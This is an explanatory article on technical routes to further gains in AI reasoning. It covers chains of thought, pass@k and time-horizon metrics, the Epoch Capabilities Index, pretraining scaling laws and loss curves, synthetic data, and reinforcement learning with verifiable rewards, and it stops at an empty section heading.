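# Technical routes to the next large jumps in AI reasoning capability

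## How current models reason and how a jump is measured

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly calculating which word is likely to come next. It can produce an essay, a piece of software or a mathematical proof this way. John Pavlus, in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), uses "reasoning" to mean reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow from one another. In September 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first widely available models trained to write out such steps at length before answering. Most leading models now do this.

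Scores on tests of mathematics, science and programming rose sharply with that release. Researchers disagree about what could produce another rise of that size. Some expect it to come from larger models, more data and more computing power. Others, including Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, think that enlarging language models will never produce human-level AI. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes companies that such sceptics have founded, but also says there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. The candidate routes include better training on text, training by trial and error, search over many attempts, models that act through tools, learned simulations of the world, changes to the model's internal design, learning after release, and AI systems that do AI research.

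### From text to the next token

The software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Nearly all current models use the transformer, a design Google researchers published in 2017. In each transformer layer, an operation called attention lets the vector at each position take in information from earlier positions, so that the vector for "it" can pick up information about the noun that "it" stands for. A small neural network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and runs the stack again.

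Engineers fix the number of layers when they design the model, so it runs the same number of sequential steps before producing each token, whether the question is the capital of France or the product of two eight-digit numbers. A longer prompt adds vectors to process in parallel but no sequential steps, because information moves only upward through the layers.

A model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps. Each token it writes enters at the bottom of the stack on the next run, so a result that took every layer to compute can be the starting point of a further computation. For example, a model that must give the product of 47 × 86 at once has almost no room for intermediate results. If it first writes 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282, it only has to add the two to get 4,042. Researchers call this intermediate text a chain of thought. A chain of 10,000 tokens gives the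 model 10,000 runs through the stack in sequence, each of which can use all the text before it.

More sequential computation does not guarantee sound reasoning, and a mistake in the chain becomes input to later steps. Researchers at Apple reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed completely under surprisingly simple conditions, and they called the models' apparent thinking an illusion. As Quanta Magazine recounts, reasoning models were soon winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 an OpenAI model solved a well-known open problem in mathematics. The Apple result has not held up as a limit on what reasoning models can do, but it remains a fair warning that their ability can vary greatly between kinds of task.

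### Training, checking and spending

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers that set the strength of the connections between its units. Large models have hundreds of billions of them. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The algorithm does this by reducing the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. Perplexity, a common measure of how badly a model predicts text, is e raised to the power of that average.

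Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model tries tasks, each attempt receives a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the token sequences in the better-rewarded attempts more probable. A verifier judges the attempts. For software, it can be a set of tests that the program must pass. For formal mathematics, it can be a proof checker, which accepts a proof only if every step obeys the rules of logic. Essays and business plans have no such mechanical check, so developers often use another model to judge them.

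Developers then freeze the parameters and release the model. After that, getting better results from the same model requires more inference compute, meaning computation at the time of use. Producing one token generally takes about two arithmetic operations for every parameter in use. A 10,000-token chain of thought therefore takes roughly a hundred times as much computation as a 100-token answer, not counting attention, which takes more computation per token as the text gets longer. A user can also use the computation for many separate attempts and let a verifier choose among them.

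### Pass@k and the time horizon

Because the choice of tokens is partly random, a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose it solves a given problem with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.05, a single attempt succeeds 5% of the time, 20 attempts contain a success about 64% of the time, and 100 attempts more than 99% of the time. If p is zero, more attempts don't help.

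For a set of problems, evaluators must calculate pass@k for each problem and then average the results. A model that always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the others has a pass@1 of 30%, and so does a model that solves every problem with probability 0.3. With ten attempts per problem, the first model still scores 30%, while the second scores 97%. Because the true probability of solving each problem is unknown, evaluators make n attempts at it, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This gives the chance that a random selection of k of those attempts contains at least one correct one.

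A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can recognise the correct attempt. One valid proof among a hundred is enough if a proof checker can identify it, but without a verifier the user still has to work out which answer is correct.

Pass@k treats all tasks alike, whether they take a person a minute or a week. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, devised the time horizon to account for task length. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each task in a collection, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human working time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Globaia, which publishes a chart of METR's data, cautions that the horizon refers to human working time, not to how long an agent runs. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in five minutes, or fail at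 it in three. Evaluators can set a higher success rate, such as 80%, which gives a shorter horizon.

### The o1 step

No single benchmark covers the whole period since 2023, because models soon score near 100% on the older tests and once scored near zero on the newer ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, deals with this by combining many tests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* put the number of underlying benchmarks at nearly 40. The statistical model behind the index gives each AI model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope a, and fits them all together so that

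expected score of m on b = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

Epoch AI's index can place two models that never took the same test on one scale, provided that other models' results link their tests. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 to 150, and the fit determines all other scores. A ten-point gap should mean the same anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Epoch AI puts the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 at about 8 points.

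These are the values for several record-setting models, and for o1-preview, in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026:

| Model | Release | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | fixed by definition |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.8 | 132.2–139.3 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
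| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Epoch refits the index as new results arrive, so the values drift a little. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts GPT-4 at 125.8 and o1-preview at 135.2, but the pattern is the same in both editions. The record rose by about 4 points in the fifteen months after GPT-4, then by more than 6 points in twelve weeks, and by another 6 before the end of 2024. The next 20 points took eighteen months and came in eleven steps, none larger than 3.2 points. Progress since o1 has been fast and fairly even, at about 14 points a year. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* also reports frequent changes of leader, with 17 since February 2024 and the typical leader lasting about seven weeks. On this index, late 2024 is therefore the clearest example of a jump rather than a steep trend.

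The index cannot establish that chains of thought and reinforcement learning caused the whole jump. It has one number per model, and between two releases a developer may change the pretraining data, model size, reinforcement learning and inference compute all at once. The timing doesn't match exactly either. Epoch AI places the acceleration in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and says only that it roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that models without the new training were also improving, by 6 points a year. The last of them to set a record among its kind, GPT-4.5, reached 137.6 in February 2025, slightly above both of the September 2024 reasoning models. For simplicity, Epoch AI counts every later model as a reasoning model, which leaves no comparison group after that date.

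Comparing closely related models gives a better estimate of how much of the o1 step came from the new recipe. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 from the same pretrained model as its V3, and in the September data R1 scores 139.7 and V3 scores 133.1. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of its Qwen3-235B. The version tuned to answer directly scores 139.0, and the version tuned to write a long chain of thought first scores 144.8. The intervals do not overlap in either pair. A gap of about 6 points with the pretraining held fixed is decent evidence that the recipe accounts for much of the step. However, the reasoning versions had different training and also produce far more text per answer, so these comparisons cannot separate the two effects.

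### Three kinds of gain

A rising score can mean that a model solves problems no earlier model could solve, solves the same problems more reliably, or solves them at lower cost. A new capability raises p, the single-attempt success rate that determines pass@k, from zero or near zero to something useful. Better reliability raises p from, say, 0.3 to 0.95. A cost reduction makes each attempt cheaper without changing p.

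The solution of an open mathematical problem in May 2026 is a new capability by any definition, since no person or machine had solved it before. Benchmark averages are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that its model of September 2026 scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. These are the company's own figures, from simulations of running time, and they show a gain in speed. The extra 7 points might come from tasks that Sol could never do or from tasks that it did only on some attempts. To find out which, we would need results for each task over repeated attempts.

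Astra is also a fairly clean example of an improvement in cost. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, found that Astra matched the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the company's general index at about 40% of the cost per task. Price per token would have been a poor guide to this improvement. Astra's price per token is 2.5 times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the cost of a finished task depends as much on how many tokens the model needs.

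A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will almost certainly look incapable of it to an evaluator who tries ten times, yet a thousand attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. If attempts become a hundred times cheaper and a verifier can pick out the right one, the lower cost amounts, for practical purposes, to a new capability. Claims that a method has taught a model something new therefore need to be tested with many attempts per problem (a large k), both with and without the method.

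### Four questions for judging a route

A new method should be compared with older ones at equal compute, because almost anything that lets a model compute for longer will raise its score. If a search procedure calls the model 50 times per problem, a fair baseline would be 50 ordinary attempts with a vote on the answer, or a single attempt with a chain of thought 50 times as long. Likewise, an extra stage of reinforcement learning should be compared with spending the same compute on more pretraining.

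Researchers usually test ideas on small models because large ones are expensive, but the gains may not continue with scale. A larger model may learn from its data what the technique supplies to a smaller one. To check, researchers can compare models with and without the technique at several sizes and see whether the gap in scores holds, grows or closes. Epoch AI points out that models of very different ability get similar scores when those scores are near 0% or 100%. A gap can therefore appear to close because the benchmark is too hard or too easy to distinguish the models.

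A gain in reasoning may not carry over to tasks unlike the training tasks. Improvement at competition mathematics, for example, is weak evidence of improvement at medical diagnosis, which has to be measured separately. Developers can tune a model to particular benchmarks, and Epoch acknowledges that its index overestimates some models for this reason. A general score can also underestimate a specialised system that is excellent in its own field. A convincing test uses problems that were written after training ended and that differ in kind from those that earned rewards.

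The final question is whether the method has appeared in a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. If it has, a company has paid to use the method at full scale and kept it alongside its other methods. Companies disclose little about how they train their best models, so a method may be in use unannounced, and the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence against it.

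## Better pretraining

The oldest way to get a better reasoning model is to make the underlying model better at predicting text. A developer can enlarge the model, give it more text, or find a training method that gets more out of the same computation. Developers measure the result with the loss, also called log-perplexity. This is the same average of −log p that pretraining reduces, but taken over text the model did not see in training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If the model gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.25 after the first three words, −log p for that token is 1.39. At a probability of 0.5, it is 0.69.

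### What ten times the compute buys

Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to their losses:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because a text can be continued in more than one way. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite model and a finite amount of training text. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations.

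Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about 5.9 × 10^23 operations. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Ten times the compute would allow roughly 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens. The penalties would then shrink to about 0.06 and 0.12, and the loss to 1.86. This would remove 29% of the avoidable loss and lower perplexity from 6.9 to 6.5. A further tenfold increase would remove a similar share of the remaining avoidable loss but require ten times as much additional compute.

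The constants are known less precisely than they are written. Besiroglu, Erdil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, reconstructed the data from a published figure and got a fit in which the same tenfold increase lowers the loss by about 0.05 instead of 0.07. The constants also change with the data and the model design, and researchers have fitted separate laws to looped models, which reuse their layers.

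### Why a small fall can matter

Even a fall of 0.07 for ten times the money can matter for long arguments, because an argument is right only if every necessary step is right. If each step succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, then n steps all succeed with probability q^n. At q = 0.99, a chain of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time; at 0.999, 90% of the time. The longest chain that a model completes half the time is ln 0.5 / ln q, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%.

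Pretraining loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy to predict. Suppose only one token in 50 decides whether a reasoning step is right, and better training lowers the average loss by 0.01 entirely through those tokens. The loss on each of them falls by 0.5, which multiplies its probability by about 1.65, for example from 0.50 to 0.82. Ten such steps in a row would then succeed about 14% of the time instead of 0.1%. Real training spreads its gains over more tokens, so this example shows what is possible but can't be used to convert loss into reasoning ability.

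In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested whether small gains compound in this way. They gave models the plan and all the facts, so the models only had to carry out a long series of simple steps. Larger models stayed correct for many more steps, even when the smaller ones were nearly perfect on a single step. However, the steps were not independent, because models made more mistakes once their own earlier mistakes were in the text. Models that wrote out their thinking largely avoided this.

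Lower loss also lets models do more tasks without written steps, but no scaling law predicts which abilities appear at which loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports that the company had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, but groundbreaking results began only with a model at a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki writes that nobody could have known this threshold in advance.

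### OpenAI's loss curve

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) is also the first long record of pretraining progress from a leading closed developer. It gives the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of code from the company's own codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. These losses aren't comparable to Chinchilla's 1.94, because they were measured on different text.

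*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI also measured a loss of 0.732 for an unreleased model. Pachocki expects further major capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which. At the recent pace, OpenAI would reach that range from 0.732 in about two and a half to four months, but that pace is estimated from less than a year of data.

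The flat stretch is as informative as the fall. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes, OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. Capability rose a great deal over the same period. In response to Pachocki, Anthropic's chief science officer published his own company's losses in Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and compared both companies' losses with scores on an in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Chinese technology site behind 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports these values for OpenAI:

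| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores on the index span 22 points. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Three successive Claude Sonnet models, from 3.5 to 3.7, all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. The loss of the pretrained model therefore does not reflect most of the gains from the reasoning recipe in 2024 and 2025. Pachocki concedes this and notes that a chain of thought greatly increases capability without changing the measured perplexity.

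There are also reasons to doubt the exact shape of OpenAI's curve. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that it may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average, an equally good model would have a loss about 0.045 higher, enough to hide a real improvement in the flat stretch. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but says OpenAI admits that the set of test code is small. Testing on code is a further weakness, because a larger share of code in the training text could lower this loss without making the model better at much else. Raschka gives that share as an example of what pretraining researchers adjust.

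Anthropic's losses offer only a partial check, because each company measures loss in its own units on its own data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, Mythos Preview 0.250 in April 2026, and an internal model 0.225 that November. The annual rate of decline roughly doubled after April, though this slightly overstates the change because the earlier models are dated by release and the last one is unreleased. Anthropic's pretraining progress therefore also sped up in 2026, but by much less than a factor of seven.

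OpenAI attributes its acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. gw (2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong commenter, suggests a more specific cause in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, in this account, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and unused compute at once. If so, the steep part of the curve reflects OpenAI catching up, and the pace shouldn't last. gw considers this the leading explanation but doesn't claim certainty. It fits the long flat stretch and the milder bend at Anthropic, though neither company has published enough to confirm it.

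### Compute and efficiency

Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, says that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and often far less. That would be under five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which was about 2 × 10^25. Until recently, growth in compute seemed to be the obvious main driver of better pretraining. Epoch estimated that the compute behind leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, and at that rate the leading models of early 2026 would have taken between 1 and 3 × 10^27 operations.

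No outsider has verified the figure. 机器之心 notes that Anthropic has been urging regulators to lower their compute thresholds, and the disclosure helps its case. The figure also covers only the training run. Kaplan says that experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning still need enormous amounts of compute, which may remain the most important resource in AI research. He argues that better algorithms have contributed so much that the size of a training run is no longer a good guide to the resulting model.

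Researchers seriously disagree about how much pretraining algorithms have improved. Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues analysed models from 2012 to 2023 in Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (95% interval: 5 to 14 months), which is a reduction of about 2.8 times a year. Aaron Scher of the MIRI Technical Governance Team, an AI policy research group, argued in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) that the rate could be about twenty times higher. Over two years, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 8 at the first rate and 3,600 at the second.

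Part of the gap arises because Epoch AI's estimate concerns loss, while Scher's concerns the compute a later model needs to match an earlier one's capability. A later model can learn from the outputs of stronger models and benefit from better reinforcement learning, advantages that the first model to reach that capability did not have. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of the historical gain to changes whose benefit grows with model size, above all the move to the transformer. If so, no single rate of efficiency improvement applies to both small and large models.

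There is no public estimate for the closed models of 2026. OpenAI has published losses without compute, and Anthropic has published losses with only an upper limit on compute for most of its models. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effect of better methods from that of larger runs.

Even then, the unknown minimum loss would be a problem. Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold increase in compute removes 29% of the avoidable loss on OpenAI's code, as in the Chinchilla example. If the minimum is 0.40, the fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 is equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute. If the minimum is 0.65, it is equivalent to a roughly 300-fold increase.

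### The supply of text

The scaling law calls for more text as well as larger models, but the supply of human-written text is limited. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho, Sevilla and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and projects that developers will exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, training a model on all of it would take about 2.7 × 10^28 operations, hundreds of times Anthropic's ceiling. But developers often train smaller models on far more text than that ratio suggests, because small models are cheaper to run. Alibaba trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, some of them synthetic. Good text about advanced mathematics or rare programming problems is much scarcer than text in general.

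Repetition helps, up to a point. Muennighoff, Rush, Barak and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models on text that they repeated to different degrees. If U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of repeats after the first pass, they found that the text is worth about

D′ = U + 15.4 U (1 − e^(−R/15.4))

fresh tokens. Four passes are worth about 3.7 times the unique text, almost as good as new data. Forty passes are worth only about 15 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4 times.

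Models can also write new training text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov, Zhao and colleagues (2024) showed that successive generations of models trained on their predecessors' output lose the rarer parts of the original distribution. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer, Dey and colleagues (2024) found that adding synthetic text to the human text, rather than replacing the human text, prevented this collapse. Developers can do that, so collapse is more a risk of careless use than a limit on synthetic data.

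In a controlled test for its model *Kimi K2* (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot AI found that training once on each of ten rewordings of an encyclopaedic text gave 28.9% accuracy on a test of factual questions, compared with 23.8% for training ten times on the same text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) found that, when the data budget was large, training on a mix of one-third reworded and two-thirds natural text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than training on natural text alone. Training on reworded text alone was no faster than training on natural text.

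### Reasoning during pretraining

Most published text records conclusions and leaves out much of the thinking behind them. One response is to add worked reasoning to the pretraining data. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter et al., 2025), a paper from NVIDIA, compared models trained from scratch with and without such data and then given the same kinds of later training. The early reasoning data produced an average gain of 19%, and extra reasoning examples in later training did not let the other models catch up.

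Hatamizadeh, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), also at NVIDIA, go further in *RLP: Reinforcement as a Pretraining Objective*. Before predicting a token of ordinary text, the model writes a short chain of thought. The reward is

log p(next token | text and thought) − log p(next token | text alone),

where a slowly updated copy of the model supplies the second probability. If the thought raises the probability of the actual next token from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is log 2, or 0.69. A thought that makes the prediction worse earns a negative reward. The method needs no answer key, so it can use any text, but writing thoughts makes each training token far more expensive.

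On a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, RLP raised the average over eight mathematics and science benchmarks by 19% relative to the starting model and by 17% relative to continued ordinary pretraining. It stayed ahead when ordinary pretraining used about 35 times as many tokens to equalise compute, and also after both versions went through identical later training. These are good controls for a first test. On a 12-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, RLP raised the average from 42.8% to 61.3%. However, both models had already seen trillions of tokens before RLP, so the results are weak evidence of how well it would work from the start. Both models are also far smaller than the leading ones, and no frontier developer is publicly known to use RLP.

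### Is the age of scaling over?

In late 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers" (quoted in *Transformer*). Many people took this to mean that pretraining had stopped producing gains. That was a reasonable description of OpenAI at the time, because its pretraining loss had hardly changed since GPT-4 and its gains were coming from other methods. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on WeirdML, a programming benchmark that allows only five submissions and no outside tools, possibly because recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions.

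The 2026 losses are strong evidence that pretraining was still improving. Two companies, measuring on different data, recorded clear falls in loss within a year of Sutskever's remark. His narrower point about research has held up better. If most of the year's Claude models took less than 10^26 operations, then better methods accounted for much of the improvement at Anthropic. OpenAI credits both research and compute for its own improvement.

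It is harder to tell how much the new pretraining has improved reasoning. 机器之心 reports that METR compared OpenAI's losses with the Epoch index and found no speed-up of similar size in capability. The gains from reinforcement learning may have slowed as pretraining improved, or the same drop in loss may not always raise the index by the same amount. Later training changed along with the pretrained models, so the published scores are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

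## Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers

The later training that makes those scores hard to interpret is largely reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR is a central part of the training behind the o1 step, and developers have since expanded it a great deal. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) cites a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute between OpenAI's o1 and its successor o3.

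### One training step

For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the software has the model produce several solutions, often 8 or 16. A verifier gives each solution a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The chain of thought doesn't affect the reward.

The algorithm then compares each reward with the others in its group. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method that DeepSeek introduced in 2024, each answer i gets a number called its advantage:

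advantage of i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation.

Here r_i is the reward of answer i, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the answers to the same problem. If two of eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each right answer then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

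Finally, the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make every token of the right answers more probable and every token of the wrong answers less probable, in proportion to the advantage. The answers often come from a slightly older copy of the model, so the algorithm corrects for the difference using the ratio of each token's current probability to its older one. It also caps the effect of this ratio to keep one update from changing the model too much. The model then answers new problems and the cycle repeats, usually for hundreds or thousands of updates.

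Right answers count for more when they are rare. A right answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is the only one in a group of eight, but only +0.38 if seven of the eight are right. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a pointless detour on the way to a right answer is reinforced along with the useful steps. Sound steps appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones, so these errors in assigning credit tend to average out, but only over many attempts.

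### When every answer is wrong

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so all eight advantages are zero. The model then learns nothing from the group, however much compute it took to generate. The same happens if all eight are right, but in that case the model has little left to learn from the problem.

A model's pass@n is the chance that a group of n answers contains at least one right one. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight contains a success only 0.8% of the time. A group of 512 does so 40% of the time, but takes 64 times as much compute. If the model never solves the problem, even the largest group won't contain a success. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) describes a theoretical result showing that, in many cases, reinforcement learning can succeed only if the starting model already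 gives the desired answers a reasonable probability.

Very hard problems are therefore poor training material until the model can solve them often enough to learn from its successes. Training on easier problems of the same kind can get it to that point, and so can better pretraining. A pretrained model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts instead of once in 10,000 may still look useless on it, but reinforcement learning now has 100 times as many correct attempts to reinforce.

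The zero comes from subtracting the group's mean, and other scoring rules avoid it. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave every wrong answer a reward of −1 and did not subtract the mean. A group of eight wrong answers then makes all eight less probable, which leaves more probability for other answers, including right ones. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way only on groups with no right answers had a higher pass@256 on difficult benchmarks than the starting model. Training on wrong answers can therefore help, but it only rules out what the model tried and doesn't show what would work.

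### Scaling curves

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one processor running for one hour) on finding out how results improve with compute. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They fitted the results with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R is the success rate on problems held out from training, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and R₀ is the success rate at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

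In their largest run on this model, B was about 1.7, which means the model makes 50% of its total gain by C_mid, 76% by twice that compute, 91% by four times and 98% by ten times. Far along the curve, a tenfold increase in compute removes about 98% of the remaining gap to the ceiling, compared with 29% of the avoidable loss in the Chinchilla example. But the ceiling was only about 0.65. Once a run is near its ceiling, more compute adds little, and further substantial gains require a change that raises the ceiling.

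Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated performance ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Higher precision helps because the programs that generate answers and the programs that train on them calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts the ratio used in the update. Two newer update formulas, CISPO and GSPO, also had higher ceilings than the common DAPO formula. Larger batches and longer chains of thought slowed progress at first but led to better final results. A larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model using one-sixth as much reinforcement learning compute.

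Other choices mainly affected how quickly a run approached its ceiling. These included how the algorithm averages over tokens and whether the processors that generate answers have to wait for those that train the model. It made little difference whether the algorithm divided the advantage by the group's standard deviation, divided it by the whole batch's, or left it undivided.

The division between the two kinds of choice is not entirely firm, because a choice that raises the ceiling of a flawed recipe may do little for the ceiling of a good one. The researchers combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL, then put back one old option at a time. The ceiling hardly moved in any of these runs, and most of the difference was in efficiency. With the old DAPO formula, for example, B fell from 2.01 to 1.77.

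The curve extrapolated well. A fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a 100,000-hour run, leaving out the earliest part, gave a ceiling of 0.645, and a fit to the whole run gave 0.655. Repeated runs suggest an error margin of about 0.02. When fitted to the same early data, a power law, the type of curve researchers use for pretraining, predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. For the run on Scout, a fit of the original curve to the first 16,000 hours also matched the run's results up to 45,000 hours.

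These forecasts cover only a two- to threefold increase in compute, and only held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems, so they are weak evidence about other kinds of task. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) forecast successfully over a hundredfold increase, but for small game-playing agents rather than language models. The average game score was too irregular to extrapolate, so they used Elo ratings, which rank agents by how often one beats another. In one of their two games, the best model size did not grow steadily with compute, and the researchers argue against expecting a scaling law for every environment.

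### Dividing the sampling budget

A developer also has to decide what to spend the attempts on. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, write the total number of sampled answers as

C = B_p × n × M,

where B_p is the number of problems per update, n the number of answers per problem, and M the number of updates. For example, 32 problems with 64 answers each over 100 updates take 204,800 answers. The same budget could pay for 800 updates with 8 answers per problem. The researchers compared such divisions on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, using about 120,000 GPU-hours.

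The best number of answers per problem rose with the budget and then levelled off. Training with few answers per problem improved the model quickly but stalled early. On problems that the starting model solved in 30% to 60% of attempts, 512 answers per problem worked best at the largest budgets, and 2,048 did no better. The number of problems per update mattered much less, unless it was so small that training became unstable.

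On problems that the starting model solved in at most 6.25% of attempts, the best group size for average accuracy was smaller than on easier problems, even though successes are rarer. Large groups use much of the compute on problems that still produce no right answer, while smaller groups leave more updates for problems the model can sometimes solve. Larger groups are better on the hard set if the developer instead wants to solve as many different problems as possible at least once in four tries.

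Cheng and colleagues attribute the advantage of larger groups partly to interference, where an update that helps with one problem can undo progress on another. Even on the easier set, some problems ended training with a success rate near zero. Larger groups spread the gains more evenly across problems.

### New abilities or better reliability?

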